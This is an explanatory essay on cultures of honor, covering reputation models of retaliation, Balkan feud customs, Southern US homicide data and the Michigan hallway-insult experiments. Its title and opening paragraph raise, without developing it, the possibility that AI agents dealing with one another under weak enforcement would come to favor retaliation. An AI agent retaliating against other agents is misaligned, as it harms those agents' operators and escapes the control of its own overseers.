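# Cultures of honor: how weak enforcement selects for retaliation, in human societies and among AI agents

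## What a culture of honor is and why its threats are hard to explain

A culture of honor is a set of norms under which a person loses standing by leaving an insult or a theft unanswered. Thrasher and Handfield (2018), in *Honor and Violence*, list cases from Pashtun tribes, Montenegro, the Turkana of East Africa, white men in the American South and criminal gangs. The usual explanation is that where wealth is easy to steal and no state reliably protects it, owners such as herders benefit from a reputation for retaliating. Because this explanation depends on incentives rather than on anything specific to herders, it raises the question of whether AI agents (AI systems that take actions over many steps toward a goal) would also come to favor retaliation when dealing with one another without an outside enforcer.

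The norms of a culture of honor are clearest in small quarrels. Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues (1996), in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, describe disputes over a little money or an offensive remark that become contests for reputation. They write that in the Old South, a man who let others push him around had in effect admitted he was an easy mark. The sum at stake hardly matters, because onlookers guess from a small dispute how a man would respond to a large one.

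Honor also covers violence that has little to do with deterring thieves. Thrasher and Handfield distinguish revenge against outsiders from violence a family or gang commits against its own members to clear its name, as in honor killings. They explain honor killings with a different model, in which the family signals its quality to possible marriage partners. The puzzle discussed here concerns only revenge against outsiders.

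A dignity culture is one in which a person's worth does not depend on how others treat them, and people take disputes to the authorities. Leung and Cohen (2011), in *Within- and between-culture variation*, contrast this inalienable worth with worth that other people confer. They also distinguish face cultures, which psychologists associate mainly with East Asia and in which standing comes from meeting the obligations of one's role. Otto (2026), in *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, distinguishes honor from dignity by whom the moral rules bind. Any moral code binds the person who might cheat, but honor beliefs also bind the person cheated, who loses moral status through someone else's act and must respond properly to regain it. Under dignity beliefs, only a person's own conduct can lower that status.

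These are ideal types, and whole societies do not fit them neatly. In *Are Mediterranean societies "cultures of honor?"*, Vignoles, Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,942 students in 11 societies and 5,471 adults in 14. Middle Eastern and North African groups gave the highest ratings of how normative honor values were in their societies, followed by Southeast Europeans, but Spaniards and Italians were much like the British, Americans and East Asians. What people thought their society expected, rather than their personal values, accounted for several psychological differences that earlier work had found between Mediterranean and other samples. Vignoles and colleagues call the label "honor cultures" oversimplistic for these societies. Their questions covered honor broadly, including family reputation and sexual propriety, so the survey is only indirect evidence about retaliation.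 Still, the result fits a definition in terms of norms. A man who privately thinks feuding is stupid may retaliate anyway if he expects his neighbors to despise him for not doing so.

### Why a thief should not believe the threat

Suppose a herder has made it known that he will retaliate against anyone who takes his animals, and a raider takes them anyway. Retaliating will take time and could get the herder killed, and it probably won't bring the animals back. If he considers only the future consequences, he will stay home. The raider can work this out beforehand, so the threat should not deter him.

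Game theorists rule out such threats with a requirement called subgame perfection, under which a strategy must be worth following at every point of the game, including points that the players hope never to reach. "Retaliate if robbed" fails this requirement because, although the herder loses nothing by it as long as no robbery happens, it calls for a further loss after a robbery.

The standard formal version is a game by the economist Reinhard Selten in which a chain store faces a possible competitor. Kreps and Wilson (1982) analyzed it in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. In herding terms, the store is a herder and the competitor is a raider. If the raider stays away, he gets 0 and the herder gets a, which is greater than 1. If he raids and the herder submits, the raider gets b, which is between 0 and 1, and the herder gets 0. If the herder fights, he gets −1 and the raider gets b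 − 1, which is negative. The game has two Nash equilibria, or pairs of plans that neither side would gain by changing alone. In one, the raider raids and the herder submits. In the other, the herder plans to fight and the raider stays away. Only the first is subgame perfect, because once the raid has happened, the herder gets 0 by submitting and −1 by fighting.

Selten showed that the prospect of deterring later raiders gives a herder no reason to fight if everybody knows how many raiders will come and what the herder stands to gain and lose. The herder gives in to the last raider because there are no later ones to deter. The second-to-last raider knows that a fight with him cannot change this, so he raids too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier raider, back to the first. Selten called this the chain-store paradox because hardly anyone expects real firms, or real herders, to behave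 this way.

### Committed types and rational bluffers

Real raiders are rarely so sure what kind of herder they face. Some herders may be committed types, who will carry out a threat even when doing so hurts them, perhaps because they enjoy a fight or cannot bear to let a wrong pass. Kreps and Wilson assumed that raiders start with a small belief that a herder is committed. That belief is enough to give an ordinary herder a reason to fight early raids, since giving in once would reveal that he is ordinary and invite later raiders. He is then a rational bluffer, who retaliates only when he expects the gain in reputation to outweigh the harm from fighting.

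Even a small belief that the target may be a committed type can deter raiders. With n raiders left, the next one stays away if he thinks the chance of a committed type is above bⁿ. In Kreps and Wilson's illustration, b is 1/2 and the belief is one in ten. That is above the threshold of 1/16 with four raiders left, but below the threshold of 1/8 with three left. So out of twenty raiders, the first seventeen stay home, and raids begin with the eighteenth. If the belief is only one in a hundred, the first fourteen still stay home. The bluffer would never prefer to abandon his plan, and the bluff also meets a stricter version of the perfection test, called sequential equilibrium, which requires beliefs to fit the moves that players have observed.

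Thrasher and Handfield apply this model to honor. On their account, an honorable person is simply someone whom nobody has yet proved weak. That would explain why nearly everyone in such a society counts as honorable, since weak and tough men behave alike until few challenges remain. It would also explain why honor is easy to lose and almost nobody regains it, since one surrender proves a man weak. Newcomers can expect to be tested because they haven't yet shown how they respond to a challenge. The sociologist Diego Gambetta, whom they cite, described prisoners who try a small violation or assault on each new arrival to see whether he will fight back. The evidence is a set of well-chosen cases, not a statistical test, but the fit is good for a model that began as an account of price wars.

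A bluffer lets the matter go when nobody is watching or when no later challenge is expected, while a committed type retaliates even then.

The model assumes that a few committed types exist, and it is not obvious why they would. Friedman and Singh (2004), in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, point out that a slight taste for revenge is worse than none, because it is too weak to deter anyone, yet its owner still loses something by retaliating whenever somebody wrongs him. It is therefore hard to see how a strong taste could get started. Once it existed and commanded respect, imitators could display the signs without fighting. Friedman and Singh compare them to the viceroy butterfly, which birds avoid because its markings resemble those of the toxic monarch, though it bears none of the burden of a milkweed diet.

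Friedman and Singh argue that small groups resolve both difficulties. Neighbors who meet all the time soon learn who really hits back, so faking is hard. They can also punish a cheat with little sacrifice, by warning others and taking their business elsewhere, so the benefits of a modest taste for revenge can make up for its harms to the avenger. The group also has a shared reputation to protect among outsiders, and it gives status to members who uphold it. Status brings first choice of things such as land and marriage partners.

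Standing can therefore make a threat credible without a fierce temperament or a bluff. If a herder who stays home would lose alliances worth more to him than what he would lose by retaliating, he is better off retaliating even after the animals are gone. Thrasher and Handfield mention ethnographic evidence of men who took revenge reluctantly, because they expected to be shamed if they did not. But this leaves unexplained why anyone takes the trouble to shame the man who stayed home. Theorists call a norm of punishing those who fail to punish offenders a metanorm. Otto's general requirement is that an enforcement practice must be self-sustaining, meaning that an individual must not gain by dropping it, even where keeping it up is a burden.

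### When a reputation for revenge pays

Whether retaliation leaves a herder better off depends heavily on who hears about it. In a made-up example, a herder faces 4 raids a year. He loses 10 in each raid and another 6 each time he retaliates. If he never retaliates, he loses 40 a year. If he always retaliates and enough raiders hear about it that raids fall to 1, he loses 16. If fewer hear and raids fall only to 3, he loses 48, which is more than if he had never retaliated.

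Write L for the loss per raid, c for the cost of a reprisal, and q for the share of would-be raiders who know his record and stay away because of it. The raids that still happen number 4(1 − q), and each costs him L + c. Always retaliating therefore loses 4(1 − q)(L + c), against 4L for never retaliating. The 4 cancels, and commitment pays when

q > c / (L + c).

Here the threshold is 6/16, or 0.375, so more than three in eight would-be raiders must have heard of him and been deterred. Reprisals that provoke counter-reprisals raise c, which raises the threshold. If c were 30 per reprisal, the threshold would be 0.75.

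A policy of retaliation can leave a herder better off over the year even though each reprisal loses him 6 and recovers nothing. A committed type retaliates without weighing that loss, while a bluffer weighs it after every raid and retaliates only if he expects the reprisal to prevent an average of at least 0.6 future raids. A bluffer who is about to sell his herd won't retaliate, because he has no future raids to prevent.

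Suppose the district now has a court that recovers part of the loss for herders who bring their case and refrain from revenge, so that they lose a net 3 per raid. A herder who never retaliates then loses 12 a year, while one who retaliates loses 16 even if raids fall to 1. Retaliating is better only if 4(1 − q) × 16 is less than 12, which requires a q above about 0.81. The herder loses as much from a reprisal as before, and raiders fear it just as much, but he now has a better alternative. If the court also fined him 4 for each reprisal, the threshold would be 0.85.

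But if a court compensates victims without deterring raiders, the herder who had kept raids down to 1 is better off giving up revenge, and raids go back to 4. In *Revenge*, a Broadstreet blog post about joint work with Alain Schläpfer, the political scientist Vasiliki Fouka describes a fuller model with the same tendency. When enforcement punishes avengers as well as offenders, it discourages the revenge that had deterred cheating, so cheating may rise in the short run. In that model, societies that rely on revenge also introduce outside enforcement in a narrower range of situations, so an honor culture can cause weak institutions as well as result from them.

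### The conditions of the hypothesis

The hypothesis is that norms of honor take hold where wealth is easy to steal, external enforcement (protection and punishment by a third party, such as a state or court) is weak, others observe how a victim responds, and people deal with one another repeatedly. Uskul and Cross (2020), in *Socio-ecological roots of cultures of honor*, explain why herding tends to combine easily stolen wealth with weak enforcement. People keep animals where land is too dry or mountainous for crops, thieves can drive animals away, and raiding supplements scarce resources. Grazing also spreads settlements far apart, so any police must cover a large area. According to Cohen and colleagues, the law on the Southern frontier was inadequate, corrupt or too far away. This overlap makes the hypothesis plausible but hard to test, because the effects of herding are difficult to separate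 from those of weak enforcement.

Observation matters because it sets q. Cohen and colleagues describe retribution as "a warning to the community", and a reprisal can warn only the people who hear of it. The later dealings need not be with the same person. In Fouka and Schläpfer's model (*Culture Clash*, 2022), the group is so large that the same two people rarely meet twice, but players can learn an opponent's record of punishing. Others see players who do not punish as weak and exploit them.

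Repeated encounters can explain revenge only if the avenger cares about later ones. Otto's model implies that revenge should be more common where people hold honor beliefs and give more weight to the future, and less common where they rely heavily on direct give-and-take between partners. Data from 128 preindustrial societies and 272 regions in 46 present-day countries support these predictions. These findings count against the view that avengers are too impulsive to consider the future. They are consistent with Uskul and Cross's argument that conduct that looks irrational in the short term can be functional in the long term.

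Weak enforcement alone is not enough to produce a culture of honor. Fouka and Schläpfer show that a group can also sustain cooperation without violence, through a reputation for cooperating, if members avoid known cheats. Avoidance works less well against theft, because a raider does not need the herder's agreement, as a trading partner does. Shunning works on a thief only if he needs something from the people who know about the theft. So portable wealth probably not only raises the stakes but also exposes owners to people they cannot avoid by choosing their partners well.

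This requires only selection, meaning any process by which dispositions that do better become more common, and no herder has to calculate a threshold. Families that fail to deter raiders may lose their herds and move away, or die out. Young men may copy the neighbor whom nobody robs. Parents may also teach the code outright. The historian David Hackett Fischer, quoted by Cohen and colleagues, wrote that Southern boys learned to defend their honor "without a moment's hesitation." Friedman and Singh assume that these processes run at different speeds: individuals adjust to their group's expectations in weeks or months, groups change those expectations over years or decades, and any inherited capacity for vengefulness shifts over generations. They chose these speeds to keep the model simple and did not measure them.

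How someone becomes an avenger probably affects whether he is bluffing or committed. Copying a neighbor's visible conduct can spread bluffing as easily as commitment, since the two look the same for most of the game. Training a boy to strike before he thinks is an attempt to make him committed, and a man raised that way may keep striking even after a court opens nearby.

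## Feuding herders and the Southern homicide dispute, 1950s to 1992

Two groups of researchers developed most of the ideas in this hypothesis before anyone combined them. Anthropologists in the Mediterranean, the Balkans and East Africa described people who retaliated and the rules they followed. Historians and sociologists in the United States argued over why Southerners killed one another more often than Northerners. The anthropologists knew a few communities well but had hardly any statistics, while the historians and sociologists had death rates for every state but little evidence about motives.

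### Honor among shepherds

John Peristiany's 1965 collection *Honour and Shame* made honor a standard topic in anthropology. One contributor, Julian Pitt-Rivers, who had worked in Andalusia, defined honor as a person's value in his own eyes and in the eyes of his society. Pitt-Rivers also explained that a man of honor avoids the courts because suing over an insult announces that somebody has wronged him and that he could not deal with it himself. People who think this way may leave a working court unused, which is one way an honor culture could keep institutions weak.

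John Campbell wrote that among the Sarakatsani, mountain shepherds in northern Greece, a young man's reputation depended heavily on his first quarrel. The quarrel often took place at a grazing boundary, where a stone thrown at his straying sheep was an insult that called for violence. This looks much like the testing of newcomers that the reputation model predicts. But the Andalusian townspeople in the same collection were not herders and had police, so the collection as a whole gave little reason to single out herding.

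Robert Edgerton tried to isolate the effect of the economy by surveying four East African peoples, the Kamba, Hehe, Pokot and Sebei, each of which had both farming and herding communities. Herders and farmers of one people share a language and much of their history, so differences between them are more likely to come from how they make a living. In an early report on the project, *"Cultural" vs. "Ecological" Factors in the Expression of Values, Attitudes, and Personality Characteristics*, Edgerton concluded that the two economies produced some differences in values and personality. In the full study, a 1971 book, herders were more independent and more openly aggressive, while farmers tended to hold back their feelings. Still, people resembled other members of their own tribe more than they resembled herders or farmers elsewhere. Edgerton relied on interviews and did not count acts of revenge.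 The herding communities may also have been farther from the nearest police post, in which case the comparison does not fully separate the effect of herding from that of weak enforcement.

### The rules of a Montenegrin feud

Christopher Boehm studied Montenegrin feuding in the field and in archives in the 1960s. According to the anthropologist Keith Otterbein, Boehm's main aim was to develop hypotheses that would apply to any feuding society. Montenegrins traced descent through men, and their households formed clans, which formed tribes. *First My Brother, Then a Blood-Taker, Then My Brother Forever* (Ergaver 2017) reconstructs the rules of feuding from written collections of customary law and from peace treaties. The highlanders of Montenegro and northern Albania had similar customs, and Ergaver describes them together.

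A feud could begin with a killing, a wound, an insult, a boundary dispute or animals grazing on another clan's land. Custom treated these offenses differently. Damage by livestock called for compensation, although the outcome depended partly on how large and rich each clan was. The murder of a guest obliged the host to take revenge, even on a member of his own family. Albanian custom distinguished deliberate killing for gain from a death in a brawl, and ideally only the first called for a revenge killing. Avenging an accident was dishonorable, so a dying man told his relatives how he had been wounded.

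After a killing, the killer's whole clan was liable. Avengers could kill a clansman who had no part in the crime, but custom forbade violence against women, children and the old, as well as poisoning shared water. The killer's clan was supposed to stay indoors for at least 24 hours to show fear and humility. If they did not, the victim's clan took it as a further insult.

Shared liability gives a man's relatives a strong reason to restrain him. The economist David Friedman points out in *Feud Law* that a murdered man cannot carry out his own threat to retaliate. A shared duty to avenge him solves this problem. In medieval Iceland, the victim's kin inherited a claim against the killer, so the threat remained after the victim's death.

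The killer's clan could not ask for mercy itself, so chieftains went to the head of the victim's household as mediators and asked him to become godfather to the other side's children. In Montenegro he could take his time, and they came back periodically until he let them in. He also needed the consent of the rest of his clan, because they too had a right to revenge. Sometimes women came along carrying babies in cradles, who represented both the godparent ties on offer and the ability of the killer's clan to survive more feuding. Among Albanians, honor required the victim's family to grant an immediate truce of only 24 hours, during which the killer had to attend the funeral alone.

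If both sides agreed to talk, they chose arbiters, who put a price on each death and wound. In 1643 arbiters settled a dispute between Montenegrin clans and the Paštrovići, a coastal community under Venetian protection. The Montenegrins owed 900 perper, or about 450 Venetian ducats, for killing a Paštrovići man. The Paštrovići owed 600 perper for killing a captain's wife, despite the rule against harming women. The arbiters awarded 150 perper for one man's wounds and ordered no payment for two other men's wounds, which they set against each other. The sides also had to form 4 sworn brotherhoods and 24 godparent ties for each of the two deaths. The arbiters and the members of a boundary commission kept a third of the money.

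Montenegrins and Albanians lived mainly by raising livestock. Herding made retaliation useful, but it also made a long feud ruinous, because a clan at war could not safely take its herds to pasture. Rules that limit a feud reduce what a clan risks with each reprisal, so retaliation is more often worthwhile. Feuding probably worked as a deterrent partly because people knew how to end a feud.

These highlanders did have governments. From 1603 the Ottoman court issued several decrees to keep the Njeguši clan off land that a coastal village claimed. The clan kept raiding, in Ergaver's view because the decrees dealt only with the land and offered nothing for the clan's dead and wounded. Peace came in 1620, after the Venetian governor of Kotor opened negotiations. In 1693 another Venetian governor ordered the Paštrovići to make peace with their neighbors according to custom. In this case, "weak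 enforcement" means that rulers were remote and did not provide the remedy people wanted.

Legal historians and anthropologists have found similar limits on feuding elsewhere. In a list of the features of feud that appears in First Things' *Art of the Feud*, William Ian Miller distinguishes feud from war by its small scale, with casualties rarely reaching double digits in one encounter. *Mediation in a feuding society*, by Chereji and Tsantiropoulos, reports that weak central control in Crete produced both the vendetta and *sasmos*, a customary practice of reconciliation. Some scholars went further, including Jacob Black-Michaud, who argued in 1975 that feud was the "cohesive force" of the Middle Eastern societies that practiced it. *Sulha Peacemaking and the Politics of Persuasion* objects that this scholarly tradition made too much of violence and too little of negotiation and compromise.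 The Balkan evidence cannot settle how much order feuding produced, because written codes record what people thought should happen and treaties survive only from feuds that ended in agreement.

Court records are better for measuring how often people took revenge. The sociologist Roger Gould used them to study murders in Corsica, an island famous for vendetta. He found that vengeance was rare and typically followed attacks by several people acting together, so he saw it as a deliberate sanction against collective aggression. Revenge would be rare if the threat of it deterred attacks, but also if most Corsicans did not take the duty to avenge very seriously.

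### Why Southerners killed more

Hackney (1969) compiled American homicide figures in *Southern Violence*. From 1920 to 1924, the homicide rate in the South was a little over two and a half times the rate in the rest of the country. In the 1930s, even Louisiana, which had the lowest rate of the eleven former Confederate states, was 74 percent above the national average. Robbery was most common in the central and western states, so the South did not have more crime of every kind.

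Hackney, a historian, treated homicide and suicide as the same aggression turned outward or inward, and combined them in a suicide-homicide ratio:

100 × suicides / (suicides + homicides).

A low ratio means that people kill others relatively often. In 1940 it was 83.7 for white Americans and 68.8 for white Southerners. Hackney ran a regression across the 48 states with measures of income, schooling, unemployment, urbanization and age, plus a variable marking the former Confederacy. The Confederate marker accounted for 28 percent of the variation in the white ratio that the other measures left unexplained. It also helped predict the white homicide rate taken by itself.

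Suicides as a percentage of all suicides and homicides can fall because people commit more homicides or fewer suicides, and only homicide bears on honor. White Southerners averaged 12.4 suicides and 5.6 homicides per 100,000 people, against 15.8 and 4.2 in the eleven most rural states outside the South. If the Southerners had matched those states in suicide alone, their percentage would have risen from 69 to about 74, so suicide accounts for about half the gap with the rural states' 79. The rural states also differed greatly among themselves. Arizona's white homicide rate was 7.5, the same as Florida's, while Iowa's was 1.3. A variable that only separates the old Confederacy from everywhere else cannot account for those differences.

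Gastil (1971), in *Homicide and a Regional Culture of Violence*, used a finer measure, an Index of Southernness that scored each state from 5 to 30 by the influence of Southern culture on its population. A Western state could therefore score high without having joined the Confederacy. The index explained more of the variation in homicide across the states in 1960 than income, education, urbanization or age did. Gastil concluded that a tradition formed before the Civil War had spread over much of the country and explained most of the difference between American murder rates and those of Canada and Australia. *Some Further Evidence on Homicide and a Regional Culture of Violence* objects to his homicide figures, which came from the Public Health Service and included even legal executions.

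A bigger weakness is that neither Hackney nor Gastil measured what Southerners thought about violence. They attributed to culture whatever their economic variables didn't explain, so the effect of any important variable they left out would be mistaken for culture. Colin Loftin and Robert Hill argued in 1974 that the missing variable was severe poverty, which average income can miss. Their "structural poverty" index combined infant mortality, illiteracy, very low schooling, very low family income, failure on the armed forces' mental test and the share of children living with one parent. Once they included it, neither the Confederate marker nor Gastil's index had a significant effect on state homicide rates.

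Hackney had already argued against poverty as the cause, noting that homicide fell in business depressions and that poor Japanese residents of Seattle were peaceful. Those examples show that poverty is not enough to produce violence, but they leave open whether deep and lasting poverty mattered in the South. The trend over time also favored the economic explanation, as Hackney acknowledged. Between 1935 and 1964, while the South was catching up economically, the gap between the white ratios of the South and the whole country shrank from 16 points to 8. Loftin and Hill's index includes single parenthood and test failures, which are not strictly poverty and may share causes with violence. Because there were only 48 states, and poverty and Southern culture were concentrated in the same ones, no index could convincingly separate the two. Later researchers tried again with county data.

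The cultural side also disagreed about where the culture came from. Slavery was one candidate, but according to an essay in American Heritage, whites who owned no slaves were at least as violent as their richer neighbors. The frontier was another, yet Canada and Australia had frontiers without becoming notably violent. Hackney favored a siege mentality, in which Southerners had learned to see threats as coming from outside. He also considered the absence of law, an explanation he drew from Wilbur Cash's 1941 book *The Mind of the South*, but he complained that Cash had the causation running both ways. In Cash's account, early Southerners' taste for private justice held back the law, while after the Civil War whites used violence because their opponents controlled the courts. Both could be true if a habit of private revenge and weak courts reinforce each other.

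### Trivial quarrels and borderland settlers

In *Homicide* (1988), the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson examined killings that police attributed to trivial arguments. They saw these arguments as contests over reputation, like the small quarrels of the Old South. Many of the killers and victims in their Detroit cases were young, unmarried and out of work, and Daly and Wilson argued that such men have more to gain and less to lose from a dangerous contest over status. Their account suggests that Gastil's explanation and that of his critics could be compatible, because poverty might raise homicide by making reputation one of the few things a man has left to defend. But it does not explain why equally poor men would behave differently in different regions.

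David Hackett Fischer offered a possible reason in *Albion's Seed* (1989). In the eighteenth century, large numbers of people left northern England, the Scottish lowlands and northern Ireland for America, and many settled in the Southern backcountry. England and Scotland had fought in their home region for centuries, and families there had raided one another's cattle with little fear of the law. Fischer argued that the migrants brought with them the belief that a man should protect his own property and punish those who wronged him. This explanation linked Southern violence to the herders the anthropologists had studied, and it didn't depend on slavery. But Fischer traced the South's lowland gentry, who fought duels, to a different part of England, so these migrants cannot account for all Southern honor. His explanation also requires the norms to have survived for generations in America, and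 a historical narrative cannot rule out that backcountry conditions created them afresh.

### Blood revenge in 192 societies

The wish for revenge is nearly universal. Daly and Wilson looked through ethnographic records on 60 societies and found blood feuds, capital punishment or at least a stated desire for blood revenge in 57 of them. A wish this common doesn't explain why some societies make revenge a duty.

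Karen Ericksen and Heather Horton addressed this in 1992 by using ethnographers' descriptions to code vengeance by kin groups in a sample of 192 societies, treating each society as one case. They found such vengeance in 90 percent of the societies, as Vasiliki Fouka reports on Broadstreet, and it was strongly associated with the absence of institutionalized justice. Because the practice is so common, its presence alone is weak evidence of how strong the norm is. H. Lang later coded societies by whether they forbid revenge, leave it optional, prescribe it but value payment equally, or prescribe it outright. The cultural database D-PLACE includes this coding as *Revenge Related Norms*. The Montenegrin clans, with their price lists and godparent ties, would probably belong among the societies that prescribe revenge but value payment equally.

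Only a small minority of societies in any worldwide sample live mainly by herding, so a practice found in 90 percent of societies must also be common among farmers and foragers. Herding is therefore not necessary for kin vengeance, and a lack of courts looks like the more general condition. But herding could still matter for the wider code of honor, which demands a response to every theft and insult, not only to the killing of a relative.

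The correlation with missing courts does not settle that either, because societies without courts also tend to have smaller populations, less wealth and stronger kin groups. A better test would compare herders with farmers where neither group has courts, and herders who have courts with herders who don't. Edgerton's comparison of farmers and herders within the same tribe came closest to this design, but he studied personality rather than feuds.

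## Nisbett and Cohen's surveys and insult experiments, 1993 to 1998

In the 1990s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen applied the anthropologists' work on herders to the dispute over Southern homicide. They adopted Fischer's account, in which borderland settlers brought a herders' code of retaliation to the South. They argued that the settlers' descendants kept this code after the frontier closed, and that it still makes Southern white men more likely to kill in a quarrel. In *Cultures of honor*, Uskul, Cross and colleagues (2019) call this link between the settlers' norms and modern violence the crux of the thesis. They add that most settlers of the northern states were farmers whose traditions favored cooperation and the rule of law.

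Gilbert's University of Michigan news story, *English cavaliers responsible for Southern predisposition to violence*, reports an early version of Nisbett's argument, in which aristocratic Englishmen brought a knightly code of honor to the South in the seventeenth century and Scottish and Irish herders reinforced it about a hundred years later. By 1996 the argument relied on the herders alone. The change matters because a knightly code has nothing to do with stolen livestock, so if cavaliers were enough to start a culture of honor, the South could have had one without herding.

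Nisbett and Cohen extended Fischer's history with predictions about which kinds of violence should differ between regions. If honor is the cause, Southerners should kill more often than Northerners in quarrels but not in robberies, and they should be more approving of violence that answers a threat or an insult but not of violence in general. An insult should also affect a Southerner more than a Northerner.

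### Killings that began as arguments

Hackney and Gastil had counted all homicides together, but Nisbett separated killings among acquaintances from killings during another felony, such as a robbery. He looked at white men in 101 mostly white towns of 10,000 to 50,000 people. After he allowed for poverty, the rate of killings among acquaintances was about three times as high in the South as in the North, Gilbert reports. In towns of 50,000 to 200,000, it was twice as high. Killings during felonies were equally common in both regions.

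The sociologist James D. Wright, who reviewed the 1996 book in Reason's *A Matter of Respect*, notes further that Southern homicide rates were highest in the cooler uplands and in areas that had no slavery, which counts against heat and slavery as explanations. Big cities in the South were no more violent than big cities elsewhere, and black homicide rates differed little between regions, so the excess was concentrated among whites in small towns.

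Poverty should increase killings during robberies as well as killings in arguments, so an excess of argument killings alone suggests a more specific cause. Poverty could still be the cause, because Daly and Wilson argue that poor men fight over status in particular. The police category of argument-related killings is also much broader than the kind the theory describes, since it includes killings over a debt or a divorce even if neither man thought his honor was at stake.

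In *Culture, Social Organization, and Patterns of Violence*, Cohen (1998) tested the prediction that where communities expect violence in a quarrel, the stable ones have more of it, because neighbors who stay put remember who backed down. Sociologists usually expect more violence where families and communities are unstable. Cohen used FBI records for 1980 to 1983 to count killings by white men aged 15 to 39 in about 3,100 counties. In the South and West, argument-related homicide was more common in counties where more people had kept the same home, or stayed in the same county, for five years. In the North it was slightly less common in such counties, but that difference could easily be chance. Counties with more two-parent families showed the same pattern.

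This is harder to explain by poverty or social breakdown, which should do the same damage everywhere. However, Cohen's regions were crude. He grouped California with Mississippi and Wyoming, reasoning that the West had a frontier history much like the South's.

### What Southerners approved of

In 1994 Cohen and Nisbett found a similar selectivity in national opinion surveys. Cohen and colleagues report that Southern white men were no more likely than others to agree that "many people only learn through violence." But they were more likely to say that a man may kill to defend his house, and to approve of a man who punches a drunken stranger for bumping into him and his wife. They were also more likely to approve of violence in raising children and to think a bullied child should fight back.

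In early figures reported by Gilbert, 36 percent of Southerners and 18 percent of Northerners supported a right to kill in defense of one's home. For defense of one's family, the figures were 80 and 67 percent. Southerners were no more likely than Northerners to think the police should be able to beat suspects.

Even on the question where the regions differed by a factor of two, most Southerners did not take the position that the theory associates with the South. A man who would shoot an intruder may also be thinking about his family's safety rather than his standing. Southern white men were more likely to call a man "not much of a man" if he failed to fight or shoot someone who had challenged him. This finding comes closest to measuring honor as a norm, because it concerns what a man loses by leaving an insult unanswered.

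*The southern culture of honor and violent attitudes* (2005) narrowed the claim further. In its analysis of the General Social Survey, rural white men from the South, the group in which the norm should be strongest, approved of violence more than others only under certain conditions.

### An insult in a hallway

Survey answers about a drunken stranger may not predict how a man reacts when a real stranger bumps into him, so Cohen and colleagues staged an insult. They recruited white male students at the University of Michigan and misled them about the study's purpose. Each student had to take a questionnaire to a table at the end of a long, narrow hallway. On the way there, a man working at a file cabinet pushed the drawer in to let him pass. When the student came back seconds later, the man slammed the drawer shut, bumped him with his shoulder, called him an "asshole" and went through a door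 marked "Photo Lab." Students in the control groups made the same walk undisturbed.

In the first experiment, a student counted as Southern if he had lived for at least six years in a state that the census assigns to the South, from Delaware to Texas. On average, the Southerners had spent 87 percent of their lives there. The researchers excluded students from Washington, D.C., and also Jewish students, because they suspected that Jewish culture would blur the regional difference. For the next two experiments they switched to Gastil's Index of Southernness, which removed Maryland and Delaware and added Arizona and New Mexico. To find enough Southerners, they also counted Missouri and Nevada as Southern in the second experiment, and those two states plus Kansas, Colorado and Maryland in the third.

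Cohen and colleagues argue that a looser definition works against their hypothesis because it adds students who are less Southern to the Southern group. That is right if the regional difference is real, but if it isn't, a definition that changes from one experiment to the next makes a chance finding more likely.

**The first experiment** had 83 students, 42 Northern and 41 Southern. Two observers, who pretended to be doing homework in the hall, rated each insulted student's reaction on seven-point scales. Northerners looked more amused than Southerners (2.77 against 1.74, p < .01). Southerners looked somewhat angrier (3.05 against 2.34), but that difference was not statistically significant. Sixty-five percent of the Northerners seemed more amused than angry, compared with 15 percent of the Southerners.

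The students then did some written tasks. In one, they finished a story in which a man named Larry keeps making passes at another man's fiancée and finally tries to kiss her. Among Southerners, 15 of the 20 who had been insulted wrote an ending in which somebody hurt Larry or threatened to, compared with 4 of the 20 who had not. Northerners wrote slightly fewer violent endings after the insult. In the other tasks, the insult did not make Southerners complete word fragments more violently (choosing "gun" over "gum," for example), see more anger in photographs of faces, or more often invent a violent beginning for a story about an ambulance.

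**The second experiment**, with 111 Northerners and 62 Southerners, used saliva samples from before and after the walk to measure cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress, and testosterone, which tends to rise before a contest. Both rose most in insulted Southerners. The students also chose how strong an electric shock they would accept in a supposed test of toughness, first in front of two other men and then privately. Southerners in general accepted stronger shocks in public than in private. The insult did not affect the students' choices or how they expected ambiguous situations to end, such as one driver cutting off another.

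**The third experiment** had 88 Northerners and 60 Southerners. Just after the bump, a 250-pound man, 6 feet 3 inches tall, came down the middle of the hallway, which tables had narrowed so that only one person could pass. He estimated how close the student came before giving way. The student then shook hands with a smaller man, who rated how domineering the student seemed. The student also guessed what this man thought of him, with a $100 prize for the most accurate guesser. If the smaller man had seen the insult, Southerners expected him to think them less manly, while Northerners hardly did. The insult did not change how Southerners rated themselves. It also did not affect answers to two questionnaires about push-ups, drinking and fast driving, where the researchers had expected boasting.

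The group averages for the main measures were as follows.

| Measure | Southern, insulted | Southern, control | Northern, insulted | Northern, control | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent ending to the fiancée story | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% | Yes |
| Rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% | Yes |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% | Yes |
| Shock accepted in public (volts) | 64 | 78 | 68 | 58 | No |
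| Expected chance of a fight in ambiguous situations | 33% | 32% | 32% | 32% | No |
| Distance at which the student gave way (inches) | 37 | 108 | 59 | 75 | Yes |
| Firmness of handshake (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | Borderline |
| Domineering manner (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 | Yes |

The strength of the positive results depends partly on the choice of test. The usual test is whether the insult changed Southerners more than it changed Northerners. Cohen and colleagues used that test for the story endings. For the hormones and the hallway, they compared insulted Southerners with the average of the other three groups, because their theory predicted that only insulted Southerners would react. Such a planned test is legitimate but easier to pass. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that neither hormone result would be significant under the usual test,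 which requires a t value of about 2. The values are about 1.3 for cortisol and 1.0 for testosterone. The hallway result would still be significant, at about 2.4.

Even in the hallway, much of the effect came from Southerners who had not been insulted. They stepped aside at 9 feet, well before the Northerners did. Insulted Southerners came less than two feet closer than insulted Northerners before stepping aside. The insult therefore changed Southerners from the most deferential group to the least. The deference of the uninsulted Southerners fits the common observation that people are unusually polite where giving offense is dangerous.

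The experiments provide limited evidence about retaliation because students could not respond to the man who insulted them, who had already gone through the door. The researchers instead measured how students treated other people afterwards, which is more like restoring a show of toughness than taking revenge.

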